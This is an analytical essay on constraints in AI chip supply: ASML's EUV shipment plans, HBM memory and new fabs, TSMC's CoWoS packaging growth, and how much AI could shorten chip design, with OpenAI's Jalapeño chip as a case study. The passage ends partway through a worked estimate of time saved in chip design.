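ASML reported shipping 48 EUV machines in 2025, "including High-NA," according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). High-NA machines are a newer type whose optics collect light from a wider angle and print finer patterns. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) gives 44 for the standard type, known as low-NA.

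The difference is almost certainly four High-NA machines. ASML recorded revenue for two of them in the fourth quarter of 2025, and Particle.news' *ASML Posts Q3 Beat, Raises Outlook on EUV Strength and High‑NA Progress* mentions one in the third, which leaves one for the first half. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also said that shipping 65 low-NA machines in 2026 would be an increase of more than 50 percent. That is nearly right if ASML shipped 44 in 2025 (a 48 percent increase), but not if it shipped 48 (35 percent).

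ASML raised its plans repeatedly during 2026. In low-NA machines per year:

| Date of statement | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | about 56 | – | – |
| April | 60 | 80 | – |
| July | 65 | 85 | 110 |
| October | 65 | 85 | about 120 |

The January figure is an analyst's reading of ASML's sales forecast. RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders* (2026) gives the April figures. In July, ASML (2026) planned to add 30 percent to its capacity for 2027 and was investigating another 30 percent for 2028. By October it was considering perhaps a dozen more machines for 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

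ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 68 a year. To reach 85 a year, ASML will need to sell about 21 a quarter. Fouquet said in October that increases of 30 percent in both years would not be enough to meet demand, according to *ASML Holding NV* (2026), a transcript of an interview about the results.

ASML can expand this quickly in part because it prepared years ago. At the peak of the Covid boom it could meet only about half of demand, so it built up capacity that it could activate when needed (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). Fouquet said in July that the existing clean rooms had enough space for both 30 percent increases.

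ASML needs new buildings to increase output much further. It broke ground on a major expansion in Eindhoven in September 2026 and expects to complete the first phase in 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). Adding space to build the machines therefore takes about as long as building a new fab. If AI made much larger orders attractive in 2027, ASML could meet them only by producing more in its existing space or in buildings it had already started.

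ASML is taking some of that risk. It was preparing for 110 machines in 2028 before it had orders for all of them, though it demands down payments that Dassen called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. But in October it was holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030 that some customers were eager to place, because it didn't want to sell out before other customers had decided. This delay may slow growth after 2028, since firm orders would give Zeiss and other suppliers more reason to expand.

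Lithography machines may not be the tightest limit even now. In January, ASML said its 2026 shipments depended partly on how quickly customers finished their fabs, and in July TSMC did not expect a shortage of equipment to hold back its expansion. Fouquet said in October that ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, weren't the limiting factor either. But he had good reason to reassure investors, and he was talking about an increase to 110 or 120 machines a year, so his statement doesn't show that Zeiss could supply mirrors for 200.

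### Building each machine faster

In July 2026, Dassen told reporters that ASML was working to ship machines 15 or 16 weeks after starting them in its clean rooms, down from about 22. According to TNW, ASML plans to do this by testing less, using clean-room cabins for production instead of research, and removing bottlenecks among its suppliers. Dassen thought ASML could reduce testing without lowering quality, and said customers were open to it.

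Shorter build times also increase output, because each machine occupies a cabin for less time. In 2025, ASML sold 48 EUV machines that took about 22 weeks each, so on average it had about 20 under construction (48 × 22 ÷ 52). If each machine took 15.5 weeks, the same 20 places could produce 68 machines a year. To build 110, ASML would need about 33 places. The planned growth from 48 to 110 can therefore be split up as follows:

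2.3 (machines per year) ≈ 1.4 (shorter build time) × 1.6 (more places)

This rough estimate suggests that a little under half of the planned growth could come from building each machine faster. It is rough because High-NA machines probably take longer to build and some places may have been idle in 2025.

The Samsung engineer thought AI couldn't do much to shorten the four to five months of assembly because it is physical work. ASML now expects to remove six or seven weeks of it by ordinary means. At least some of that time went to precautionary testing. A chipmaker would rather wait for a fully tested machine when machines are plentiful, but when they are scarce, it may accept a small risk of having to fix something in the fab to get the machine a month sooner.

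During the shortage of 2021 and 2022, ASML shipped some machines before it had finished testing them, and completed the tests at the customer's site. This gets machines to fabs sooner, but installation can then take longer, which offsets some of the time saved at ASML.

AI could help ASML decide which tests it can safely drop. The company has records of hundreds of EUV machines, and an AI could look for tests that almost never find a fault, or whose results ASML could predict from earlier measurements. Polishing and coating the mirrors would be harder to shorten. ASML hasn't published how the remaining 15 weeks divide between assembly, alignment and testing, so nobody outside the company can say how much further it could cut that time.

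### Getting more wafers from each machine

ASML can also increase capacity by making machines that process more wafers per hour.

| Machine | Type | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E | Low-NA, current | 230 |
| NXE:3800F | Low-NA, from 2027 | 260 |
| EXE:5000 | High-NA, first model | 110 |
| EXE:5200B | High-NA, current | 175 |

In Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Dassen said that if ASML sold 30 percent more low-NA machines in 2027 than in 2026, the 2027 machines would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than the 2026 ones. The average machine sold in 2027 would therefore be about 12 percent more productive (1.45 ÷ 1.30). Most of that gain comes from ending production of an older, slower model, because Zeiss will no longer supply its optics. The 3800F will arrive only in small numbers in 2027 and will matter more from 2028.

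Upgrades to machines already in fabs take effect even sooner. ASML (2026) said in a July interview that many are mainly software, so installing them takes little machine time. Revenue from service and upgrades in the third quarter was €3.3 billion, €400 million more than ASML had forecast. ASML hasn't said how much capacity the upgrades add across all its machines, but they need no new cleanroom and few new parts, and AI might speed up some of the engineering involved.

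High-NA machines process fewer wafers per hour than low-NA machines but may need fewer exposures. Intel found that one High-NA exposure could replace three low-NA exposures, according to Malik in *The Future Of EUV*. A low-NA machine that exposes each wafer three times finishes about 77 wafers per hour (230 ÷ 3), compared with 175 for the newer High-NA model. High-NA machines lose this advantage on layers that a low-NA machine can print in one exposure, and they cost up to $400 million each.

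High-NA machines are also harder to use for large AI chips, because with today's masks they can print only about half the usual area at once, roughly 430 square millimeters. The H100's processor die measures about 814 square millimeters, so a High-NA machine would have to print it in two halves and join them precisely. In September 2026, Samsung and TSMC joined Intel in backing a move to 12-inch masks, which could raise chip output on High-NA machines by 40 percent, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). Fouquet expects the move in the first half of the 2030s, so it won't increase chip supply in the next few years.

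Chipmakers also need time to learn to use a new type of machine. ASML shipped the first High-NA machine in the fourth quarter of 2023, and the machine exposed its first wafer in the third quarter of 2024, most of a year later. Installing a standard EUV machine takes three to four months. In July 2026, about two and a half years after that first shipment, Intel announced that it was using High-NA machines for some of its processors. Samsung plans to begin volume production with them in 2028, and TSMC around 2030.

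Some of this delay came from immature machines, which ASML had to improve while customers tested them. TSMC's date is later partly because of cost, as it has described High-NA as too expensive. If AI designed a much better lithography machine, the first copy would face similar delays. ASML does not expect the next generation after High-NA until the second half of the 2030s.

### What the deliveries add up to

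ASML sold about 300 EUV machines from 2018 to 2025. Suppose all of them are still in use and process an average of 160 wafers per hour, roughly the rating of the model ASML is phasing out. In the table below, patterning capacity means the number of wafer exposures all the machines together could do in an hour.

The table's figures for new machines in 2026 and 2027 are consistent with Dassen's 45 percent. Its 2028 figure is based on the assumption that ASML will build 110 machines, most of them the faster 3800F.

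| Year | New machines | Wafers per hour, new machines | Machines at year-end | Growth in machines | Growth in patterning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 209 | 365 | 22% | 28% |
| 2027 | 85 | 232 | 450 | 23% | 32% |
| 2028 | 110 | 250 | 560 | 24% | 34% |

In 2027, for example, the 365 existing machines can do about 61,600 exposures per hour, and 85 new ones add about 19,700, or 32 percent. If upgrades made the existing machines 5 percent faster during the year, capacity would grow by about 37 percent. Over the three years, the number of machines rises 1.9-fold and patterning capacity rises 2.3-fold.

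The result depends somewhat on the starting number of machines. Capacity would grow by 34 percent in 2026 if there were 250 machines at the end of 2025, and by 24 percent if there were 350. The table counts machines when ASML ships them, but they add usable capacity a few months later.

These rates are about twice the 14 percent a year that SEMI projects for leading-edge wafer capacity. The two measures differ partly because newer processes use EUV for more layers of each chip. If the average wafer needed 10 percent more exposures each year, 32 percent more patterning capacity would allow only 20 percent more wafers (1.32 ÷ 1.10). Memory makers also buy many of the machines.

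Even so, 20 percent is more than the 16.8 to 18.2 percent that the Samsung engineer expected with AGI. ASML's plans fall far short of the 200 machines a year that would change his mind, but they would nearly double its output in two years, even without AGI. Judging by lithography alone, his forecast therefore looks too low, though other parts of the supply chain could limit growth to the rate he expects.

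### Alternatives to ASML's EUV machines

Chipmakers can already make fairly advanced chips without EUV by printing a single layer in several passes on a DUV machine. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips this way, and Chinese companies still rely on the method because export restrictions prevent them from buying EUV machines. The extra passes take up machine time and add chances for errors, so the method becomes expensive for the finest layers of newer chips.

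It also does little to reduce dependence on ASML, which has an estimated 94 percent of the market for lithography machines of all kinds, according to trend's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and plans to increase its capacity for them by 30 percent in 2027. Chipmakers could relieve a shortage of EUV machines by using immersion machines for less demanding layers, but they would have to redesign their processes.

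The Japanese company Canon sells a machine that presses a pattern into a soft coating, like a stamp, instead of projecting it with light. Canon introduced it in 2023 and claims it can print patterns fine enough for 5-nanometer chips. But the stamp touches the wafer, so a stray particle can damage both. It is also difficult to align many layers precisely enough. Memory chips tolerate defects better than processors do, so memory makers are more likely to use the machine in volume first.

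China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Substrate, an American start-up, is developing a machine that prints with X-rays from a particle accelerator and also hopes to start production in 2028.

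A newcomer that built a working machine would still be far from supplying large numbers of them. ASML delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use EUV for volume production until about 2019. AI might shorten the research considerably, but a newcomer would still have to find suppliers for its own mirrors or light sources and persuade chipmakers to risk expensive wafers on an unproven machine. With High-NA, ASML already had the suppliers, the customers and years of EUV experience, and it still took two and a half years to go from the first shipment to a commercial product. If a rival shipped its first machine in 2028 and progressed equally fast, it would contribute little to chip supply before about 2031.

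## How fast memory and packaging capacity can grow

ASML's plans would let chipmakers print many more processor dies. But to turn those dies into AI chips, manufacturers also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging lines to join the memory to the dies. TSMC's capacity for this packaging has grown about ninefold in three years. Memory makers have been selling their HBM a year in advance, and the largest of them expects shortages until the end of 2030.

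### How memory makers build HBM

HBM starts as DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. Memory fabs make DRAM wafers in much the same way that other fabs make processor wafers. For HBM, the manufacturer also etches thousands of narrow holes through each die and fills them with copper to create vertical connections. It then grinds the wafer thinner than a human hair, stacks 8, 12 or 16 dies on a base die that exchanges data with the processor, bonds them together and tests the stack. Tech Times' *SK hynix DRAM Capacity Roadmap Revealed* (2026) counts nearly 20 more steps for HBM than for ordinary DRAM.

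A chip designer such as Nvidia won't buy HBM stacks in volume until it has qualified them, which means testing samples with its own processor. If the samples fail, the memory maker has to fix the problem and submit new ones. Epoch AI names shifting qualification dates as one reason HBM sales grew unevenly in 2024 and 2025.

HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, partly because the vertical connections take up space on each die. Memory makers also lose more dies, because one bad die or bond can ruin a whole stack.

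Some invented numbers show how these two effects combine. Suppose HBM needs twice the area per bit, and each of the 12 bonds in a stack succeeds 97 percent of the time. Then 69 percent of stacks work (0.97¹² ≈ 0.69), and the area per working bit, compared with ordinary DRAM, is:

2 (area per bit) ÷ 0.69 (share of stacks that work) ≈ 2.9

If 99 percent of bonds succeeded, 89 percent of stacks would work, and the same wafers would yield 28 percent more HBM. Taller stacks would fail more often. With 16 bonds and a 97 percent success rate per bond, only 61 percent would work. A Micron executive said in June 2026 that the real ratio is still increasing (S&P Global, 2026).

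### Moving wafers from ordinary memory to HBM

The quickest way to make more HBM is to use DRAM wafers that would otherwise go into phones and PCs. SK Hynix earned 58 percent of HBM revenue in early 2026, and Samsung and Micron earned 21 percent each, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). Tech Times reports that SK Hynix processes about 550,000 DRAM wafers a month and uses roughly 30 percent of them for HBM, a share that analysts expect to approach 40 percent by 2027.

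The table shows how that change would affect output if the total number of wafers stayed the same. It measures output as the number of ordinary DRAM wafers that would hold the same number of bits, so three HBM wafers count as one.

| SK Hynix, per month | 30% for HBM | 40% for HBM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers for HBM | 165,000 | 220,000 | +33% |
| Wafers for ordinary DRAM | 385,000 | 330,000 | −14% |
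| HBM output | 55,000 | 73,000 | +33% |
| Output of all memory | 440,000 | 403,000 | −8% |

SK Hynix's HBM output rises by a third, but its total memory output falls by 8 percent. To double its HBM output by shifting wafers from ordinary memory, it would have to use 60 percent of its wafers for HBM and make 43 percent less ordinary memory. It would also need more equipment for etching the vertical connections and stacking the dies. In January 2026 it announced a 19 trillion won ($12.9 billion) packaging plant in Cheongju, according to PC Gamer's *'We have to support memory consumption for AI infrastructure'*.

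AI chips need HBM roughly in proportion to their computing power. The B200 has 77 gigabytes of HBM per H100-equivalent, almost the same as the H100's 80. If future chips keep that ratio, HBM output has to grow about as fast as sales of compute, which have been growing 2.5-fold a year.

Epoch AI estimates that worldwide HBM sales grew 1.9-fold in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion. The four leading US designers of AI chips increased their HBM spending faster, from about $12 billion to about $32 billion, judging by their total spending on components and memory's share of it. Their share of the world's HBM purchases therefore rose from about two-thirds to more than 90 percent.

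Much of the difference had previously gone to China. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US export controls closed off that market. The American designers can't repeat this gain, because buying every remaining stack would increase their supply by only about a tenth.

### New memory fabs

Memory makers need more DRAM wafers to keep growing. Much of their growth used to come from denser chips, but one speaker in AllMind AI's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call* said that new processes now bring smaller gains, that HBM is using up wafers, and that adding wafer capacity requires new fabs.

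| Fab | Schedule | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | HBM wafers from February 2026 | – |
| Micron's first Idaho fab | First wafers in mid-2027 | Brought forward in December 2025 |
| SK Hynix Y1, Yongin | First cleanroom in February 2027, volume production in the fourth quarter | First cleanroom 3 months earlier |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | Building complete in the first half of 2027, volume production in late 2028 | Construction resumed after a pause |
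| SK Hynix Y2, Yongin | Groundbreaking in July 2027, first cleanroom in June 2029 | Whole Yongin site complete 12 years earlier |

M15X contributes first, with HBM wafer production due to begin there in February 2026, according to HotHardware's *SK Hynix Accelerates New Fab Timeline As AI Memory Demand Surges* (January 2026). Micron gave its new date for Idaho on its December 2025 earnings call, as summarized by MarketBeat (2025). Micron had also announced a second fab in Boise, but according to its *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), it would not package HBM in the United States until its American fabs made enough DRAM wafers.

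SK Hynix plans four fabs at Yongin and will open the first, Y1, gradually. The company moved up the opening of Y1's first cleanroom from May to February 2027, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix to Invest $15 billion in Yongin Semiconductor Cluster* (2026). The first volume wafers will follow eight to ten months later, after crews have installed and set up the machines, according to *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026).

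The first machines at SK Hynix's Y1 fab in Yongin will support only about 20,000 wafers a month, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (Wang, 2026). That is less than 4 percent of the company's current DRAM output, or 12 percent of its HBM wafers. Each of Y1's six cleanrooms can eventually process 60,000 wafers a month. SK Hynix plans to start them six months apart and reach the full 360,000 in the first half of 2030. If all those wafers went to HBM, the company would have more than three times as many HBM wafers as in 2026.

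SK Hynix will complete the whole Yongin site in 2033 instead of 2045, mostly by starting the later fabs sooner. Faster construction will open Y1's first cleanroom only three months early. The difference is good evidence that the original schedule depended much more on how much memory the company expected to sell than on how long a fab takes to build.

When SK Hynix (2026) announced Y2, it said it would construct the buildings on a fixed schedule but add cleanrooms and machines in line with demand. Memory makers fear being left with too much capacity when prices fall. If the company became more confident about demand, it could fit out an empty building faster than planned, though it would need the machines. According to Tech Times, industry sources warned that a delay to one type of machine could hold up an entire cleanroom.

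SK Hynix told suppliers that it plans to go from 550,000 DRAM wafers a month to about a million by 2030 or 2031, which is growth of 13 to 16 percent a year. If HBM's share of those wafers doubled to 60 percent over the same period, the company's HBM wafers would increase 3.6-fold, or about 30 to 40 percent a year. Denser chips would add to this growth, but it would still be far below 2.5-fold a year.

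In June 2026, SK Hynix warned that faster construction still wouldn't meet projected demand for AI memory (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). In August, its chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, said he expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030 (The Korea Times). That date is plausible, since Y1 won't be full until 2030 and Y2 will have barely started, though SK Hynix has a reason to predict a long shortage because it wants customers to sign long contracts.

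### How packaging works

CoWoS is TSMC's main type of advanced packaging. In its original form, TSMC first makes a wafer of interposers, thin silicon layers with dense wiring and vertical connections. It bonds tested processor dies and HBM stacks side by side onto the interposers. Then it fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer to expose the vertical connections, and cuts the wafer into pieces. Each piece goes onto a substrate, a larger board that carries power and signals between the package and the rest of the server. A final test shows whether everything works together.

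Ordinary packaging can't provide enough connections between the processor and its memory. Intel's EMIB-T makes these connections through small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of a large interposer.

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below come from analysts and the press. Epoch AI collected the figures for 2023 to 2025. Those for 2026 and 2028 come from Taiwanese press reports summarized in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). The figure for 2027 comes from market talk reported by Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

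| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 | about 130,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2027 (expected) | at least 200,000 | 1.5-fold |
| 2028 (planned) | 260,000 | 1.3-fold |

Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2026 is lower, at 90,000 to 110,000, but it is based on older forecasts. The research firm TrendForce expects 120,000 to 140,000, according to techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*.

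These wafer counts measure the area that TSMC can package, and packages are getting larger. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* gives their sizes in reticles. A reticle is the largest area that a standard lithography machine can print at once (858 square millimeters). TSMC already makes packages with 5.5-reticle interposers and plans 14-reticle ones for 2028. If all customers moved to the larger size, twice as many wafers would yield about a fifth fewer packages (2 × 5.5 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.79), though each would contain far more computing power.

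### Why packaging has grown faster than fabs

CoWoS capacity has grown faster than fab output partly because it started small. During 2025, TSMC added capacity for about 32,500 CoWoS wafers a month. Worldwide output of 3 to 5 nanometer wafers rose by about 110,000 a month on average that year, judging by Epoch AI's estimates. That increase was more than three times as large, but output grew only about 1.5-fold because it started from a much larger base. As CoWoS gets bigger, its growth rate is falling toward that of the fabs.

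Packaging is also easier to expand. An interposer's wiring is much coarser than a processor's, so TSMC can print it without EUV machines. Packaging takes fewer steps, too. Chen gives lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, whereas an EUV machine takes more than a year to arrive.

Other companies can also take over some of the packaging work. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's partners, which are specialized packaging and testing firms, are expanding. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports that Amkor, ASE and UMC are getting more orders from customers that can't find room at TSMC. It also cites analysts' estimates that Intel's EMIB-T lines could handle the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2028. This would add about a sixth to TSMC's planned capacity, whereas only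 ASML could increase the supply of EUV machines by that much by then.

A new packaging plant can still take years. SK Hynix is building one for HBM in Indiana for more than $4 billion. The US government finalized the plant's subsidy in December 2024, but the cleanroom won't open until the second half of 2028, and volume production will begin in the third quarter of 2029. TSMC has expanded much faster in Taiwan, where it already had sites, staff and suppliers, so the physics of packaging explains little of the delay in Indiana.

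Equipment is the packaging input with the clearest delay, partly because of indecision over orders. In July 2026, Chen reported that TSMC hadn't yet decided how to divide its orders among equipment makers, which feared they would have to deliver late as a result. Die-bonding machines could become particularly scarce, because memory makers need them to stack HBM and packaging firms need them to join HBM to processors.

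Substrates may become a tighter limit as packages grow. The 9.5-reticle package that TSMC plans for 2027 needs a substrate of 120 by 150 millimeters, more than twice the area of the interposer on top of it. A substrate that large warps easily when it heats up. To keep it flat, substrate makers use glass cloth that expands very little, which only a few companies can make. If demand for the cloth exceeded what these companies could make, new packaging lines would have to wait for it, however quickly TSMC installed its machines.

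### What limits AI chips now

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the four leading US chip designers still used only a small share of processor wafers in 2025. Their share of CoWoS packaging fell from nearly all of it early that year to 80 to 85 percent as TSMC expanded, while their share of HBM kept rising and was over 90 percent for the year.

The HBM figure is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks. Epoch AI measures HBM supply by how much memory makers sold, and hardly anyone buys HBM except for AI chips. The designers' share would therefore be high even if some HBM production lines were idle. For CoWoS, Epoch AI estimates capacity instead, so the remaining 15 to 20 percent could include spare capacity, other customers' chips, or errors in the estimate.

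The behavior of buyers and sellers is more convincing. Micron had allocated all of its 2026 HBM by the end of 2025. One of its executives called the gap between demand and supply the largest he had seen in 25 years in the industry, as Epoch AI reports. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the EUV machines in them. Memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19 to 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. (Part of the increase simply reflects more memory per chip.)

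Epoch AI's component data end in 2025, but the constraints probably still rank in the same order in late 2026. techsoda cites projections that the shortfall in CoWoS packaging capacity would shrink from about 20 percent early in the year to 10 percent by its end, and argues that HBM has become the main constraint. But TSMC's chief executive still called CoWoS capacity extremely tight in July. Processor wafer supply is also becoming more of a constraint, since AI will take most of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026.

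Memory is thus the most likely limit on AI chips for now, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027. During that time, packaging dies faster would mostly leave chipmakers with dies they had no memory for.

### Which of the two AI could speed up sooner

AI engineering could probably speed up packaging before memory. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks, so engineers can try a change and see the result about six times a year. An HBM engineer who changes the DRAM die has to wait for new wafers, then for stacking and testing, and then for the customer. If that takes four months, the engineer can make only three attempts a year.

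Many of the hard problems in packaging can also be simulated. Engineers have to predict where heat will build up, how a large package will bend and which bonds will crack. These effects depend on structures far larger than a transistor, and engineers understand the physics fairly well. AI could compare many designs before anyone builds one, and it might find designs that need smaller substrates or less of a scarce material.

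Better yields would add less output. TSMC reports yields above 98 percent for its 5.5-reticle packages, so perfect yields would produce at most about 2 percent more of them. AI would help more by bringing larger packages and newly built lines to the same yield sooner.

A modest improvement could matter more in HBM. In the earlier example, raising the success rate of each bond from 97 to 99 percent produced 28 percent more HBM from the same wafers. The example's numbers were invented, so real gains may be smaller, but they wouldn't require a new fab. Memory makers already learn quickly from one generation to the next. Micron said that output of its newest type, HBM4, was rising about twice as fast as output of an earlier type had, and that yields were improving faster than it expected.

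New materials will take longer. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Inside SK hynix's $655 million chip test bed*, an executive at the equipment maker TES said that evaluating a material typically takes six months to two years, partly because companies first have to find suitable machines and get time on them. To shorten that wait, SK Hynix is setting aside part of Y1 for a shared test line with 51 machines. The foundation that will run it hopes to bring new technologies to market at least 30 percent faster, but hasn't explained how it arrived at that figure.

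AI could choose better materials to test, so that companies need fewer trials, and it could schedule the machines more efficiently. The trials would still need wafers and machine time, which are hardest to spare during a shortage because companies can't sell the wafers they use for tests.

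## What automated engineering can shorten in chip design and production

Engineers can change a chip design in a day, but they then wait months for the fab to make the new version. AI could do the engineering much faster, but how much time it saves overall depends on how much of a project is engineering rather than waiting.

### From first design to volume production

OpenAI designed Jalapeño with Broadcom to run AI models, and the chip's history is unusually well documented. The table compares its timeline with the usual time for each stage.

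| Stage | Usual time | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, layout and verification | 18–24 months | 16 months from first hiring |
| Mask making | 2–3 months | about 6 months for masks, wafers and packaging together |
| First wafers | 3–5 months | (included above) |
| Packaging and assembly | 2–3 months | (included above) |
| Debugging and qualification | 2–5 months, if the first version works | about 7 months (planned) |
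| Ramp to volume | depends on supply | about a year (planned) |

The usual design time is for a custom chip designed from scratch, according to Tom's Hardware. Designing a leading-edge chip takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor* (2026). Mask making takes two to three months for the most demanding chips, according to *ZettaLith* (2025). Wafer fabrication takes 14 to 20 weeks on advanced processes, according to a 2021 industry estimate cited in *Between Spark and Silicon* (Zihao Wang, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* gives nine to twelve months from tape-out to production if the first chips work. After mask making and wafer fabrication, that leaves two to five months for debugging and qualification.

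Verification, in which engineers check that the design does what it should, runs alongside the design work and often accounts for more than half of a project's cost. When the first chips come back after tape-out, engineers debug them and write software for them. They then qualify the chip for production by testing it at different voltages and temperatures and under prolonged stress.

*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that OpenAI began hiring a design team in mid-2024 and reached tape-out in November 2025. By late August 2026, OpenAI had been testing real chips for three months, so the first ones must have arrived around May. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company was still qualifying the chip in late August and planned to start using it by the end of the year. Most of the output will come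 in late 2027.

Volume production will therefore come about two years after tape-out. Even if an AI had finished the whole design in one day, OpenAI would still have faced those two years. Some of that time is probably due to shortages of the newest HBM and TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers, both of which Jalapeño needs.

The usual times for masks, wafers and packaging add up to at least seven months, but Jalapeño took about six. OpenAI and its partners probably overlapped some of the work or paid for priority in the fab. For example, a fab can start on a chip's first layers while the masks for later layers are still being made.

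Negele, in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, examined the steps from tape-out to mass production for GPUs made on existing processes. He found that companies could probably shorten this path further by spending more than makes economic sense today. If AI made it much more valuable to have a new chip one month sooner, companies would have reason to pay for shortcuts they now reject.

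### How much AI sped up Jalapeño

OpenAI (2026) announced that Jalapeño had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and said it believed this was the fastest development of any comparable chip. The nine months exclude a lot of preparation, since Tom's Hardware reported that the two companies had already worked together for more than 18 months by October 2025. OpenAI also described the nine months as "from design to production," although production hadn't started.

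Jalapeño took 2 to 8 months less than the usual 18 to 24 months if counted from the first hiring, and 9 to 15 months less by OpenAI's count. It isn't clear which comparison is fairer, because estimates of the usual time rarely specify a starting point.

It is also unclear how much of the saving came from AI. OpenAI says its models helped engineers explore designs and shortened rounds of design, measurement and verification. It also credits AI with making the circuits for matrix arithmetic 10 percent smaller. But Broadcom reuses a lot of its logic from one customer's chip to the next, which speeds up any project. Shan and his coauthors also mention heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very capable team.

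AI seems to have helped at least as much after the chips arrived. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to get three models that weren't in its original plan running well on the chip within two months. OpenAI says AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. It also has a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5 percent, so engineers can check much of their code without a real chip.

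### Tests of AI in chip design

The best-known experiment in this field led to a long dispute. In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, matching or beating human engineers' results. The system learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which it placed the blocks one at a time and then received a score for the whole arrangement, based on estimated wire length and crowding. Google used the resulting layouts in its TPUs.

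Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's method and found in 2023 that older algorithms and commercial software generally did as well or better. Google objected that the San Diego team hadn't first trained the system on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and let it stand with an addendum.

The dispute matters little for development time, because arranging the large blocks is only one step in a layout. Even on the most favorable reading of the evidence, the system would leave most of an 18-month project unchanged. The team behind the system, now known as AlphaChip, has since founded Ricursive, a company that investors valued at $4 billion, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026).

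Newer AI agents attempt a whole design. The agent in *Design Conductor* designed a simple processor that can run Linux. A few months later, its developers gave it newer models, and it took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running AI models, according to *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026). These results, which the developers reported themselves, suggest that agents can work through many steps of a design with little help. But a commercial AI chip also has to meet strict limits on speed, power and area at once, and human teams often need many extra months of revisions to do that.

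The companies that sell chip design software claim large gains from their own agents. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* collected these claims and found that nearly all the measurements came from the vendors or their customers. A selection:

| Company | Task | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | Validating logic code, compared with its own tools without agents | up to 50 times faster |
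| Cadence | One round of verification | from five weeks to less than a day |
| Synopsys | From specification to verified code, compared with 4–6 months for a team | 2 times faster, up to 5 in select cases |
| Synopsys | Debugging (early evaluations) | 25–40% |
| Fujitsu | Writing logic code | 10–30% more productive |
| Empyrean | One layout task | from four weeks to one |

Speedups are smaller for broader tasks. Synopsys claims a 50-fold speedup for validation, but usually only a twofold one for the whole path from specification to verified code. Doubling the speed of that path would save two or three months.

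Agents have helped most with verification because they can test code quickly and get a clear pass or fail. Layout is harder because a single run of a layout tool can take days or weeks, according to a Cadence executive, and engineers have to weigh speed, power and area against each other. More computing power could shorten the runs, but that gain is separate from any gain from agents thinking faster.

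To see how such gains combine, Wang divided a hypothetical chip project into five stages and assumed a speed-up for each. Code takes 15 percent of the time and becomes four times as fast, verification takes 35 percent and becomes twice as fast, and layout takes 20 percent and becomes 1.25 times as fast. Production takes another 20 percent and hardly changes, and testing the finished chip takes 10 percent and improves a little. He adds 3 percent for the extra work of checking what the AI does:

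time left = 0.03 + 0.15/4 + 0.35/2 + 0.20/1.25 + 0.20/1.03 + 0.10/1.2 ≈ 0.68

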